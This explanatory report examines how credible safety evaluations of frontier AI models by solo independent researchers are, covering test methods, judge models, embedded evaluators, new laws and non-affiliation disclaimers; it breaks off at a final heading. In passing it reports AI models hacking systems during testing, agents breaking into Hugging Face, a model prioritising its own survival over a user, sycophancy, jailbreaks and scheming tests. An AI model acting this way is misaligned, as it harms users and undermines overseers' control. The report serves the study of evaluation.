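# How credible are safety evaluations of frontier AI models by independent individual researchers?

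## Who tests frontier models, and what a study by one person involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether a model can do something harmful, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluator might tell a model to break into a practice computer, or might pose as a user who is losing touch with reality and record the model's replies. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce said evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety, but that it's hard to say at any given time whether they are sufficient.

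Companies, governments and research groups run many of the safety tests on frontier models. Solo evaluators design, run and publish others as individuals, without working for the developer or an evaluation organisation. Whether to believe them depends a good deal on how the testing works and who else is doing it.

### The vocabulary of testing

In a first-party evaluation, a developer tests its own model, and in a third-party evaluation, someone outside the company tests it. Developers often use "third-party" more narrowly. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* uses the term for tests that confirm or add evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards, and describes a programme of invited experts. A solo evaluator, who works without an invitation, is a third party only in the broad sense.

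Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. The card is a report on the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude 4, for instance, Anthropic wrote that the model might report its user to the authorities if it saw evidence of wrongdoing and had been told to "take initiative".

The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits within which an evaluator tests a model. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the harness supplies a set of tools and a target computer, and the model has to find a "flag" hidden in that computer. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to bring out the most a model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several methods: rewording the prompt, changing settings such as how varied the answers are, training the model further, getting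 round its safeguards, and building helper software around it. With too little elicitation, a dangerous model may look harmless. AISI admitted that its own elicitation fell far short of what a determined user could achieve.

A judge model is an AI model that grades another model's answers. Evaluators use one because a single study can produce thousands of replies, too many for a person to read comfortably.

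### Who does the testing

Developers test first because they have the model before anyone else. Occasionally they also test a competitor's model, which is an unusual form of third-party evaluation. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report one half of an exchange in which Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, with some of the external safeguards switched off.

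Government institutes test models before and after release. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the AISI documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, part of a series of cases in which models tried to compromise other people's systems during testing.

Specialist evaluators also test frontier models. NPR reported one estimate that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. The best known is METR, a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff. CNBC (2026) reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Apollo Research and Transluce do similar work. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, has grown to roughly 30 people, and large consulting firms such as Accenture have begun to enter the field.

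Academics also test models, sometimes alone. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested whether four models would look up safety evidence before making a deployment decision. Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed the rate at which they did so by at most 21 percentage points. Tafveez is the paper's only author but lists an address at the University of Michigan, an institution readers already know. The solo evaluators considered here have no such address.

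Real examples take some care to identify, because "independent" is a word people apply to themselves and to others fairly freely. Three from 2025:

- Sam Paech built Spiral-Bench, a test of how readily chatbots feed a user's delusions. A later paper that he wrote with Princeton researchers gives his affiliation as "Independent".
- Steven Adler ran a series of experiments on whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would put its own survival ahead of its user's safety, which Zeff (2025), in *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios*, reported. Adler had worked at OpenAI. He had left by January of that year, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, and Frazier and Adler (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, bill him as an independent researcher. So he was unaffiliated, though hardly a stranger to the company.
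- Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The label "independent researcher" comes here from an AI-generated summary, OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), and so deserves less weight than the other two.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts outside assessments by purpose: confirming the developer's own tests, studying the same safety question by different methods, or providing expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation often requires a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, and providing expertise requires a developer that wants it. Someone working alone is therefore best suited to studying the same question by a different method.

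### A solo study, step by step

The work starts with a claim to test, and developers' publications are a good place to find one. After the Claude 4 system card came out, Theo Browne took its finding about Claude reporting users to the authorities and built SnitchBench, which puts other models in the same position. Willison (2025), who recreated the test in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, wrote that the results suggested Claude was less unusual than people had assumed. The question suited one person because it was narrow, concerned behaviour that anyone could provoke, and could be answered without secret documents.

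For its test cases, Spiral-Bench uses 30 opening prompts in six categories, from mania and psychosis to plain intellectual exploration. Each prompt starts a 20-turn conversation, so a single model produces 600 replies. Another model, Kimi K2, plays the user, so Paech doesn't have to type that side. Kimi K2 is told to be a "seeker" who is curious, overeager and increasingly deluded.

That choice of character can affect the result. Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well on a separate set of tests in *AI Induced Psychosis*, which used different personas. *AI Induced Psychosis* attributes the difference to Claude being susceptible to the seeker but not to the other characters. If so, neither result is wrong, but neither measures "delusion reinforcement" in general, and a reader who saw only one would be misled about the model.

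Once the cases are written, the evaluator sends them to the model, nearly always through its API (application programming interface), the paid channel by which one program sends text to a model and gets its answer back. The AISI has released Inspect, the framework it uses to write its own tests, as free software. API costs are modest. The safety benchmark *Risky-Bench* (2026) ran entirely through commercial APIs, with about 1,000 task runs for each of seven AI agents, at an estimated total of $1,500. The token counts and prices listed beside that estimate give a total closer to $2,400, and several of the seven were their makers' cheaper models, so a study of flagship models would cost more. Some authors pay these costs themselves. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) has a single author, who paid the API bill for all the runs before November 2026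 and used API credit for the rest.

API access is cheap, but most people don't talk to chatbots that way. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used Paech's published framework to run 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half by pasting messages into the ordinary ChatGPT window by hand. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o's bad behaviour was nearly twice as intense as in the chat window, and it pointed users to outside help 40 times less often. ChatGPT-5 differed less between the two, and in the opposite direction. The team also tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that the behaviour had completely reversed. A solo study that uses the API therefore shows only how a model behaved through the API at the time of testing.

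In Spiral-Bench, a judge model, GPT-5, then scores each reply on nine criteria, including pushback, sycophancy and harmful advice. GPT-5 was therefore grading its own replies when it came top of the early rankings, with 87 points against 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. Kirgis and colleagues provide a partial check, because two research assistants also graded the conversations in their study. The assistants agreed with each other only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours), and each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. None of the main results changed when the team replaced GPT-5's grades with the human ones. This supports the grading of ChatGPT-5 against ChatGPT-4o, the only pair they compared, though the team included Paech. It doesn't rule out that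 GPT-5 favours its own replies over those of other companies' models.

Judge models also make more obvious mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* describes a judge that marked down an agent in a multi-agent system for errors the agent was only reporting. The AISI guards against such mistakes by calibrating its automatic graders against human experts' scores, and it still advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone. Hiring experts is much harder for a researcher paying out of pocket.

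The last step is to publish, which a solo evaluator can do without anyone's permission, even in a blog post, as Adler did. Paech released his evaluations, chat logs and code along with the scores, which is why the Princeton team could use his framework to find the difference between the API and the chat window.

### The institutional setting in late 2026

While individuals worked from the outside, the large developers began to let some evaluators in. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in alarmed the public. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". At the end of that month the largest American developers signed a voluntary White House accord that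 includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic was the first to embed outside evaluators, bringing in staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic pays for the work directly but has said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It has also said that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

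OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, as its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR will examine alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

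Most outside commentators say this is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objected that OpenAI in many cases approves the teams' members. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The blogger thezvi gave what is probably the fairest judgment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which is that these are credible partners doing valuable work that no law required, but on terms that fall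 short of the September pledge. People have also started to argue over what the evaluators may publish.

State legislators have been writing rules in the meantime. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who work in the evaluation field themselves, survey the new laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Starting in 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks by qualified professionals.

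Under California's SB 813, from September, an organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO), which checks AI systems against set criteria. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five IVOs, and a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to undergo an assessment by a federally licensed IVO every six months.

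None of this is much use to a person working alone. Every embedded evaluator so far belongs to an organisation. Team size can't be the whole reason, since only three people investigated the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI. They spent six days on site, and AI agents did much of the reading. But two of the three worked for METR, which OpenAI already knew.

The laws seem slightly more open to individuals. Kalkar and colleagues expect that an IVO could be anything from an established firm to "an individual consultancy", though this is their reading of where the system is heading. A sole practitioner would still have to satisfy the state on expertise, independence and methods. Similarly, developers who sign the EU's AI Code of Practice must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists their requirements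 as technical expertise, which may be academic or professional, and strict security and confidentiality procedures. One person could easily have the expertise, but strict security would be harder for someone working from home.

Designation and registration concern people who want official standing. Someone who buys API access, tests a released model and posts the results needs neither, and the embedding agreements don't prevent this work. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluations, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can all act as evaluators without belonging to an evaluation organisation. Solo evaluators can therefore still work the way Paech and Adler did in 2025. Under the new arrangements, however, readers can compare a solo evaluator's blog post with reports from teams who have seen training data and unreleased models.

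## What independence means, and which ties threaten it

Readers comparing Paech's scores with a report from a team embedded in OpenAI will probably want to know who was free to publish their findings. The embedded team has seen far more, but on terms that OpenAI agreed to, while Paech works alone and has no contract. That difference may not be enough to call Paech independent and the team compromised, or to trust them accordingly.

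An evaluator can be independent of a developer in one way and tied to it in another. For example, someone who takes no money from OpenAI may still want to work there, and a nonprofit that writes its entire report itself may still need the company's permission to begin the next one.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. Infrastructure here means the computing power, model access, test data, tools and funding that testing depends on. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to continue this work over time. A lone researcher who answers to nobody but can't afford to run a test twice therefore doesn't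 meet the definition.

### The parts of independence

Money is the tie people usually think of. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer has opted in, or has commissioned and paid for them. A fee creates a conflict of interest, which is a tie or incentive that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. Even without a fee, the developer may still restrict what the evaluator reports. Philanthropic grants threaten independence less. Adan and colleagues count them as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, since no provider can take them back at will. Funding also poses little threat to the independence of a solo evaluator who pays API bills out of savings.

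A job with a developer can also threaten independence, whether it is current, past or hoped for. Someone who left a developer last year may still have friends there, or a grudge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditing organisations in either direction. Equity needs separate treatment because a former employee may hold shares for years after leaving, and those shares gain value when the company does well.

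Control over publication means deciding whether, when and in what words the results appear. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with excessive control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence, or at least its perceived credibility. Solo evaluators are more independent in publishing than in any other respect, since they can publish without asking anyone.

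Independence also includes choosing what to test, which is easier to overlook. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which several governments' safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff are credited as co-authors. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, the tests ran on a lead institute's platform, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. Co-authorship is therefore poor evidence of control over an evaluation. Solo evaluators choose their own questions, within the limits of their access.

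The last part of independence is freedom from people who would gain from a *bad* result, such as a rival company or an audience that enjoys alarming news. It gets less attention than it should because most discussion of independence concerns pressure to go easy on the developer.

Adan and colleagues call a team's independence "partial" when it controls its design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects and the joint exercises, no team that controlled its design but not its infrastructure got beyond this level. They haven't yet applied the scheme to outside evaluators in rich countries, and their sample includes only projects with good public records. Still, the description fits a solo evaluator with an API account very well.

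### What the AEF-1 standard requires

The closest thing to a common rulebook is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Version 1 is dated 4 December 2025, and its first author is Conrad Stosz of Transluce.

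The standard applies to one evaluation at a time. According to Adan and colleagues, it requires enough technical access, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time. The minimum access is open-ended querying of the model, and the ideal is a view of its internals. Evaluators must also have "analytic autonomy", meaning they decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 for the rule that payment must not depend on the findings. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence.

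SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, has published an account of how it complies. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it says in every public document which arrangement applied. No developer may exercise organisational or financial control over its work. SecureBio chooses the methods and writes up the evidence itself. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but has no authority to remove an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

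A solo evaluator could meet much of this. Ordinary API access allows open-ended querying, nobody pays for a particular answer, and a conflict-of-interest statement takes only a paragraph. Time is less of a problem than for invited teams, because the model is already on sale. Computing power depends on what the evaluator can afford. Adan and colleagues object that organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting of such standards, and may have built in assumptions that poorer evaluators can't satisfy. That worry seems fairly small for tests through a public API, but it grows quickly for tests that need access to a model's internals.

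A standard doesn't ensure that people follow it. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports published before AEF-1 and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. A solo evaluator who states all three therefore does better on disclosure than much of the field did in early 2025. The experimental evidence is mixed on whether such statements make readers judge more accurately, and it needs separate discussion.

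### Who may hold shares

Brundage and colleagues discuss equity in more detail than anyone else. They recognize that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Letting all of these experts audit without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest, but excluding them all may leave too few qualified auditors.

The paper's compromise depends on a person's role. The lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company under audit and should disclose indirect conflicts. Anyone else on the audit may hold shares but must disclose them. The ban is limited to direct equity because many people own a small stake in an AI company through an index fund, and the paper leaves detailed rules on such holdings to later work. It also acknowledges that former employees of a private company can't easily sell their shares at short notice. Where a long cooling-off period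 would exclude too many people who have recently left a developer, it suggests giving them a narrow technical job as a subcontractor rather than the lead role.

These rules are for audits that use a company's confidential information, and Brundage and colleagues set aside tests of public products. Applied to a solo study, the rules would disqualify an evaluator who owns shares in the developer. They allow a conflicted expert to take part only if someone else leads the audit, and a person working alone is always the lead. The same person could join a larger audit in a junior role after disclosing the shares.

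Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers, and suggest that the threshold may have to be higher. An individual consultant whose only client is a developer would far exceed any plausible threshold. Brundage and colleagues also want a strict boundary between auditing a company and selling it other services, such as consulting.

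Ideally, the company under test wouldn't pay its auditor at all. The money could come from insurers, regulators or an industry levy instead, though Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum convene the frontier developers to pay into a common fund. This would make evaluators less dependent on any single company, but not much less dependent on the industry, since its own body would help start the fund.

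The people proposing these rules also have interests. Brundage works at AVERI, a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably get more work if auditing spread. (Steven Adler is also a co-author, though the paper says that its authors don't all endorse every claim.) That is a reason to give their case for more auditing somewhat less weight. It is a weaker reason to doubt the limits on shares and fees, which would constrain their own organisations.

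### Cases that strain the definition

Developers offer free API credits for safety research. Adan and colleagues count these as giving the evaluator only partial control, because the provider can stop them. They also warn that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could jeopardise their future access. But the credits are often worth little, and many professionals could pay for a study the size of *Risky-Bench* themselves if a developer took offence and withdrew them. Credits matter more to someone who wants to retest every new model for years. Paying customers also depend on the developer, which can close their accounts. Evaluators should disclose credits, but credits are a weak reason to disbelieve a one-off study.

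A former employee with shares is a harder case. If she tests her old employer's model and finds nothing wrong, the result serves her financial interest, so readers should want strong supporting evidence. If she reports a serious fault, she goes against that interest, but resentment could also influence her, and an outsider can rarely tell how much of it there is. Her shares also matter when she tests another company's model. The ban in *Frontier AI Auditing* covers equity in the company under audit, so someone who holds OpenAI stock could lead an audit of Claude with, at most, an indirect conflict to disclose, even though she might benefit from a bad score.

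A researcher who hopes to be hired by a company she tests has no tie to put in a register, because the company hasn't paid her, she owns no stake in it, and she may not have applied yet. A cooling-off period would help by stopping her from joining a company within months of testing it, but nobody can impose one on a person who works alone. It is unclear which way her hope would bias her, since a flattering report might please a future employer, but so might finding faults its own staff had missed. At best, readers can hope she will disclose that she is looking for work in the industry.

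An evaluator who sells safety products has the opposite incentive from most paid auditors. If his company makes a filter that blocks dangerous requests, every model that fails his test helps him sell it. He could truthfully declare that he has no connection with the developer and still leave out his main conflict of interest.

An author's following is a subtler tie of the same kind. The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues list, such as registers, cooling-off periods and disclosure of financial or advisory ties, don't readily cover a newsletter that gains readers whenever a chatbot does something sinister. Yet an evaluator has many opportunities to make such behavior more likely. Bowman and colleagues describe a simulation in which an AI auditor put OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in charge of a city's water during a drought. The model found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times more water per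 person than the slums, and it eventually emailed reporters about it. But the auditor had first added a notice to the simulation that a file of press contacts was available. Bowman and colleagues report this and call the move "somewhat gratuitous". An author seeking attention could leave out the notice and still write a headline that was literally true.

Finally, an evaluator might take no fee, as SecureBio sometimes does. This removes the most visible tie, but an evaluator who needs a company's cooperation to see its next model still has something to lose. Brundage and colleagues describe this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could put continued access at risk. The relationship can also build up over time, as when METR helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI later made it an embedded assessor. That sequence isn't evidence that METR went easy on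 OpenAI, which may well have picked METR because it does good work. But a reader can't tell which explanation is right by checking who paid.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators to reduce bias from familiarity and the risk that a company gradually captures them. Brundage and colleagues put the field at a few hundred full-time specialists in January 2026, so there aren't many people to rotate. Solo evaluators who test public models have an advantage here because they don't need a company's invitation to test the next model.

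### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models, which provides a useful test of how far incentives determine results. Each company chose its own tests and had a commercial reason to find fault with the other's models. Each also ran the same tests on its own models, which it had a commercial reason to favor. If incentives alone determined the results, each company would have reported that its own models did better.

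Anthropic's half came out differently. Bowman and colleagues used an agent built on Claude to generate simulated conversations, about 1,000 of 32 turns each plus 250 longer ones for the misuse scores, and had Claude Opus 4 grade them. Overall, they judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. They judged GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 less favorably, which often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests. They reported that extreme sycophancy, in which a model goes along with apparent delusions, was especially common in GPT-4.1 and their own Claude Opus 4.

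OpenAI, testing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, also published a mixture:

- Claude did best of all the models at obeying the operator's instructions when a user tried to talk it out of them, slightly ahead of o3.
- Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.
- On questions designed to provoke false answers, Claude refused as often as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more.
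- In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

This does not prove that rivals make neutral judges. The companies had agreed to the exchange, and Anthropic showed OpenAI its results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. Each knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models, which gave both a good reason to be polite. OpenAI also cited Anthropic's results as outside validation of what it had already found about its reasoning models, and said more than once that GPT-5 had since improved matters.

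The design of the tests mattered at least as much as the companies' motives. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI took prompts that its human testers had found by attacking its own models and replayed them to other models. This biased the test in Claude's favour, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well and warned readers against a strict comparison. In Anthropic's half, the worry was that Claude would favour Claude models when grading. Bowman and colleagues hid each model's identity from the judge, except in the rare cases where a model named itself, though a judge might still prefer a familiar style.

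Both companies declined to make precise numerical comparisons, because each knew its own models better and had more access to them. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools didn't work well with that model. Even a competitor with ample staff and money, and with some safety filters relaxed for it, had less access than the developer.

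### From independence to credibility

People who trust solo evaluators more than developers are usually relying on an argument like this:

1. Developers have a stake in how their models score.
2. Evaluators with a stake produce biased results.
3. A solo evaluator has no stake.
4. So a solo evaluator's result is more credible than a developer's.

Developers have a stake in the results of safety evaluations. A bad result can delay a release or bring hostile press coverage, and Brundage and colleagues point out that fear of a backlash could tempt companies to obscure safety information. But a developer also has good reasons to find faults before its customers do, including protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits. It can want both honest tests and flattering publications. If so, bias is more likely to enter when the company decides what to publish than when its staff run the tests.

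Evidence from other industries supports the claim that stakes bias results. Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems, and that financial auditing slid into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. An auditor competing for a client's next contract can drift towards the answer the client would like without realising it. These cases apply imperfectly to first-party testing, though, because an outside auditor who bends a result relies on appearing neutral, whereas everyone knows who wrote a developer's system card and can read it warily. The 2025 exchange is a closer comparison. The interested parties published several results that didn't suit them, although this was a single exercise between two companies on their best behaviour. A stake therefore makes bias more likely, but it doesn't show that a particular result is biased.

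Accountability can also offset an evaluator's stake in the result. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues. Solo researchers already put their names on everything they publish, which slightly favours working alone, provided they use their real names and have reputations to lose.

The argument is weakest where it claims that a solo evaluator has no stake. A solo evaluator usually has no contract, but the cases above include five other ways for an unaffiliated person to have a stake: credits, shares, a hoped-for job, a product to sell and a following to please. Not all of these incentives favour the developer. Someone selling a product or seeking readers may gain from an alarming result, so a reader who corrects only for bias in the developer's favour will make the wrong correction.

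An evaluator with no stake in the result can still be wrong. In one scenario in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the automatic grader scored Claude below o3. OpenAI then found that the grader had made mistakes, and that the two models did about equally well once these were taken into account. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to leave the error alone. A disinterested but inexperienced evaluator might have published the original, mistaken scores in good faith.

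Invented numbers help show how bias and incompetence each affect what a reader should believe. Suppose a model either has a certain fault or doesn't, and an evaluator reports either a fault or an all-clear. The weight of a report is how many times more likely the evaluator is to make it when it's true than when it's false. A report with a weight of 1 is worthless.

| Evaluator | Reports a fault when there is one | Reports a fault when there is none | Weight of a reported fault | Weight of an all-clear |
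|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled developer, inclined to play faults down | 40% | 1% | 40 | 1.65 |
| Skilled seller of safety products, inclined to play them up | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 10 |
| Disinterested evaluator with a poor test | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

As the argument from independence would predict, the developer's all-clear is almost no evidence here that the model is sound. But its admission of a fault is the most informative report in the table, because a company inclined to play faults down rarely invents one. The seller's warnings are weak evidence of a fault, but his all-clear is fairly strong evidence that the model is sound. The disinterested evaluator has no bias but is still the least useful of the three when there is a fault to report, because the test can barely tell a faulty model from a sound one.

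Such percentages aren't available for real evaluators, and a solo evaluator with a *good* test could beat both of the others. Designing a good test takes skill, which independence doesn't provide. Brundage and colleagues list deep expertise as a requirement separate from independence, and legislators have started to do the same. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025, which Kalkar and colleagues describe, would offer a voluntary licence to verification organisations that can show they are independent from the AI industry and that their methods are rigorous enough for the risks they assess.

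## What a non-affiliation disclaimer says and leaves out

Readers usually have to rely on a solo evaluator's own statement to know whether the evaluator has a stake in the result. Often that statement is a single sentence, the non-affiliation disclaimer, in which the author states that they did not do the work for, with or on behalf of the developer, and that the developer does not endorse it.

*Responsible AI Model Evaluations* (Naik, 2026) reports 26,500 tests on seven models from three companies, using a public set of prompts called RedBench. It ends with a typical disclaimer: "No affiliation with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, or the RedBench authors is implied." Naik presumably means that he has no affiliation with them, though he literally denies only implying one. He doesn't mention who paid for the API calls, where he works or whether he owns shares in any of the three companies. Some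 readers would like to know, because he recommends Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to people choosing which model to deploy, though nothing suggests that he has such a tie.

Other disclaimers vary in how specific they are. The code repository *Claude Self Study*, which collects observations of Claude's behaviour, is "not affiliated with or endorsed by Anthropic". *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which has four authors, denies any "financial relationship, consulting arrangement, advisory role, or other affiliation" with the developers whose models it tested. *AusClinBench* (2026) is more specific still. Its sole author, Epstein, is a general practitioner with a university address who tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules. He writes that he "holds no equity, consultancy, advisory role, grant or other financial relationship" with their makers, apart from paying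 for access.

### Endorsement and employers

Researchers include such a sentence partly for legal reasons. A published test of Claude has to use the name, which is Anthropic's brand. The Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, forbids using a name in a way likely to confuse people about who made, sponsored or approved something. Writers may still use a brand name to identify the product they are discussing, provided they don't suggest that its owner backs them. Companies can also set their own rules for how outsiders use their names and logos.

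People could easily mistake a project called *Claude Self Study* for Anthropic's own, so its author has a good reason to add a non-affiliation disclaimer. The disclaimer makes confusion less likely, though it probably wouldn't be enough if the site copied Anthropic's logo and colours. It would work just as well if the author owned Anthropic shares, because whether Anthropic endorses a study has nothing to do with the author's finances.

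Authors also use disclaimers to separate their views from an employer's. Joseph Marks works in internal audit at the British bank NatWest. In a footnote to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), he says he did the research "in a personal capacity" and that the bank had no role in it. Brundage and colleagues use a single footnote for nearly 50 authors, warning readers not to assume that any author's organisation endorses the paper.

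*False Fixed Points* (2025) goes further and lists what the work did not use, including the employer's facilities, data, source code and trademarks. It adds that, to the author's knowledge, no clause in the employment contract gives the employer a claim to the work. These statements protect the author if the employer complains, but readers learn very little about bias from them.

### The inference to independence

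Many readers will take "not affiliated" to mean "independent", and some evaluators encourage this reading. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation, whose website carries safety scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, says, "No commercial affiliations — our findings are driven by evidence, not product interests." But a lack of commercial ties doesn't show that evidence drives the findings, because an organisation without such ties can still run a bad test or want the attention that an alarming result brings.

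The inference is weak mainly because "affiliation" normally means a job or a formal partnership, and most of the ties that can bias an evaluator are neither. Free API credits can bias a researcher, for example, but few people would call the recipient an affiliate. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic was giving outside safety researchers $1,000 in API credits, sometimes more, and OpenAI up to $1,000.

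A researcher may also receive gifts from an AI company for reasons unrelated to safety research. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was offering maintainers of large open-source projects six free months of its $200-a-month plan, worth $1,200 in total. A maintainer could use that plan to test Claude and truthfully deny any affiliation. Epstein also used a subscription to test three Claude models, but he paid for it and told his readers so.

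Former employees of a developer can also write the disclaimer. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that Miles Brundage was a policy researcher at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, the auditing institute. He could truthfully say that he is not affiliated with OpenAI. This would mislead hardly anyone, because his old job is in the headline, but most former employees aren't well enough known for readers to recognize the connection. Someone who signed a confidentiality agreement to see an unreleased model could write the same disclaimer, even if the agreement stopped them from publishing the worst of what they saw.

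A company's support for outside researchers can go well beyond a few API credits. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how, in spring 2026, the company let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR design and run their own studies of how people use Claude. Each group's study drew on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic paid for these runs and supplied the groups' API credits, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final set-ups. The company has been open about all of this. Still, a Stanford researcher who took part works for Stanford and could truthfully describe herself as unaffiliated with Anthropic.

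*SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial filter for harmful text, explains what its author means by calling it independent. The filter's maker, Tuteliq, engaged a firm called ImproveIT Solutions, which commissioned and funded the study. Tuteliq itself provided free access and its own harness. The author nevertheless controlled the design, analysis and conclusions, and Tuteliq could correct only factual errors. "This is the sense in which we call it independent," the author writes. The same statement includes the sentence "The author received no payment from Tuteliq," which is true but would have misled readers on its own.

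A disclaimer written in the present tense also leaves out past and future ties. *Response drift across frontier large language models* says that no author "has" a relationship with a developer, and Epstein says that he "holds" none. Neither verb covers a job that ended last year or one that the author hopes to get next year. That is probably just how people write these statements, but a reader can't tell whether the omission was an oversight or a careful choice of words.

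### How much the sentence should change a reader's mind

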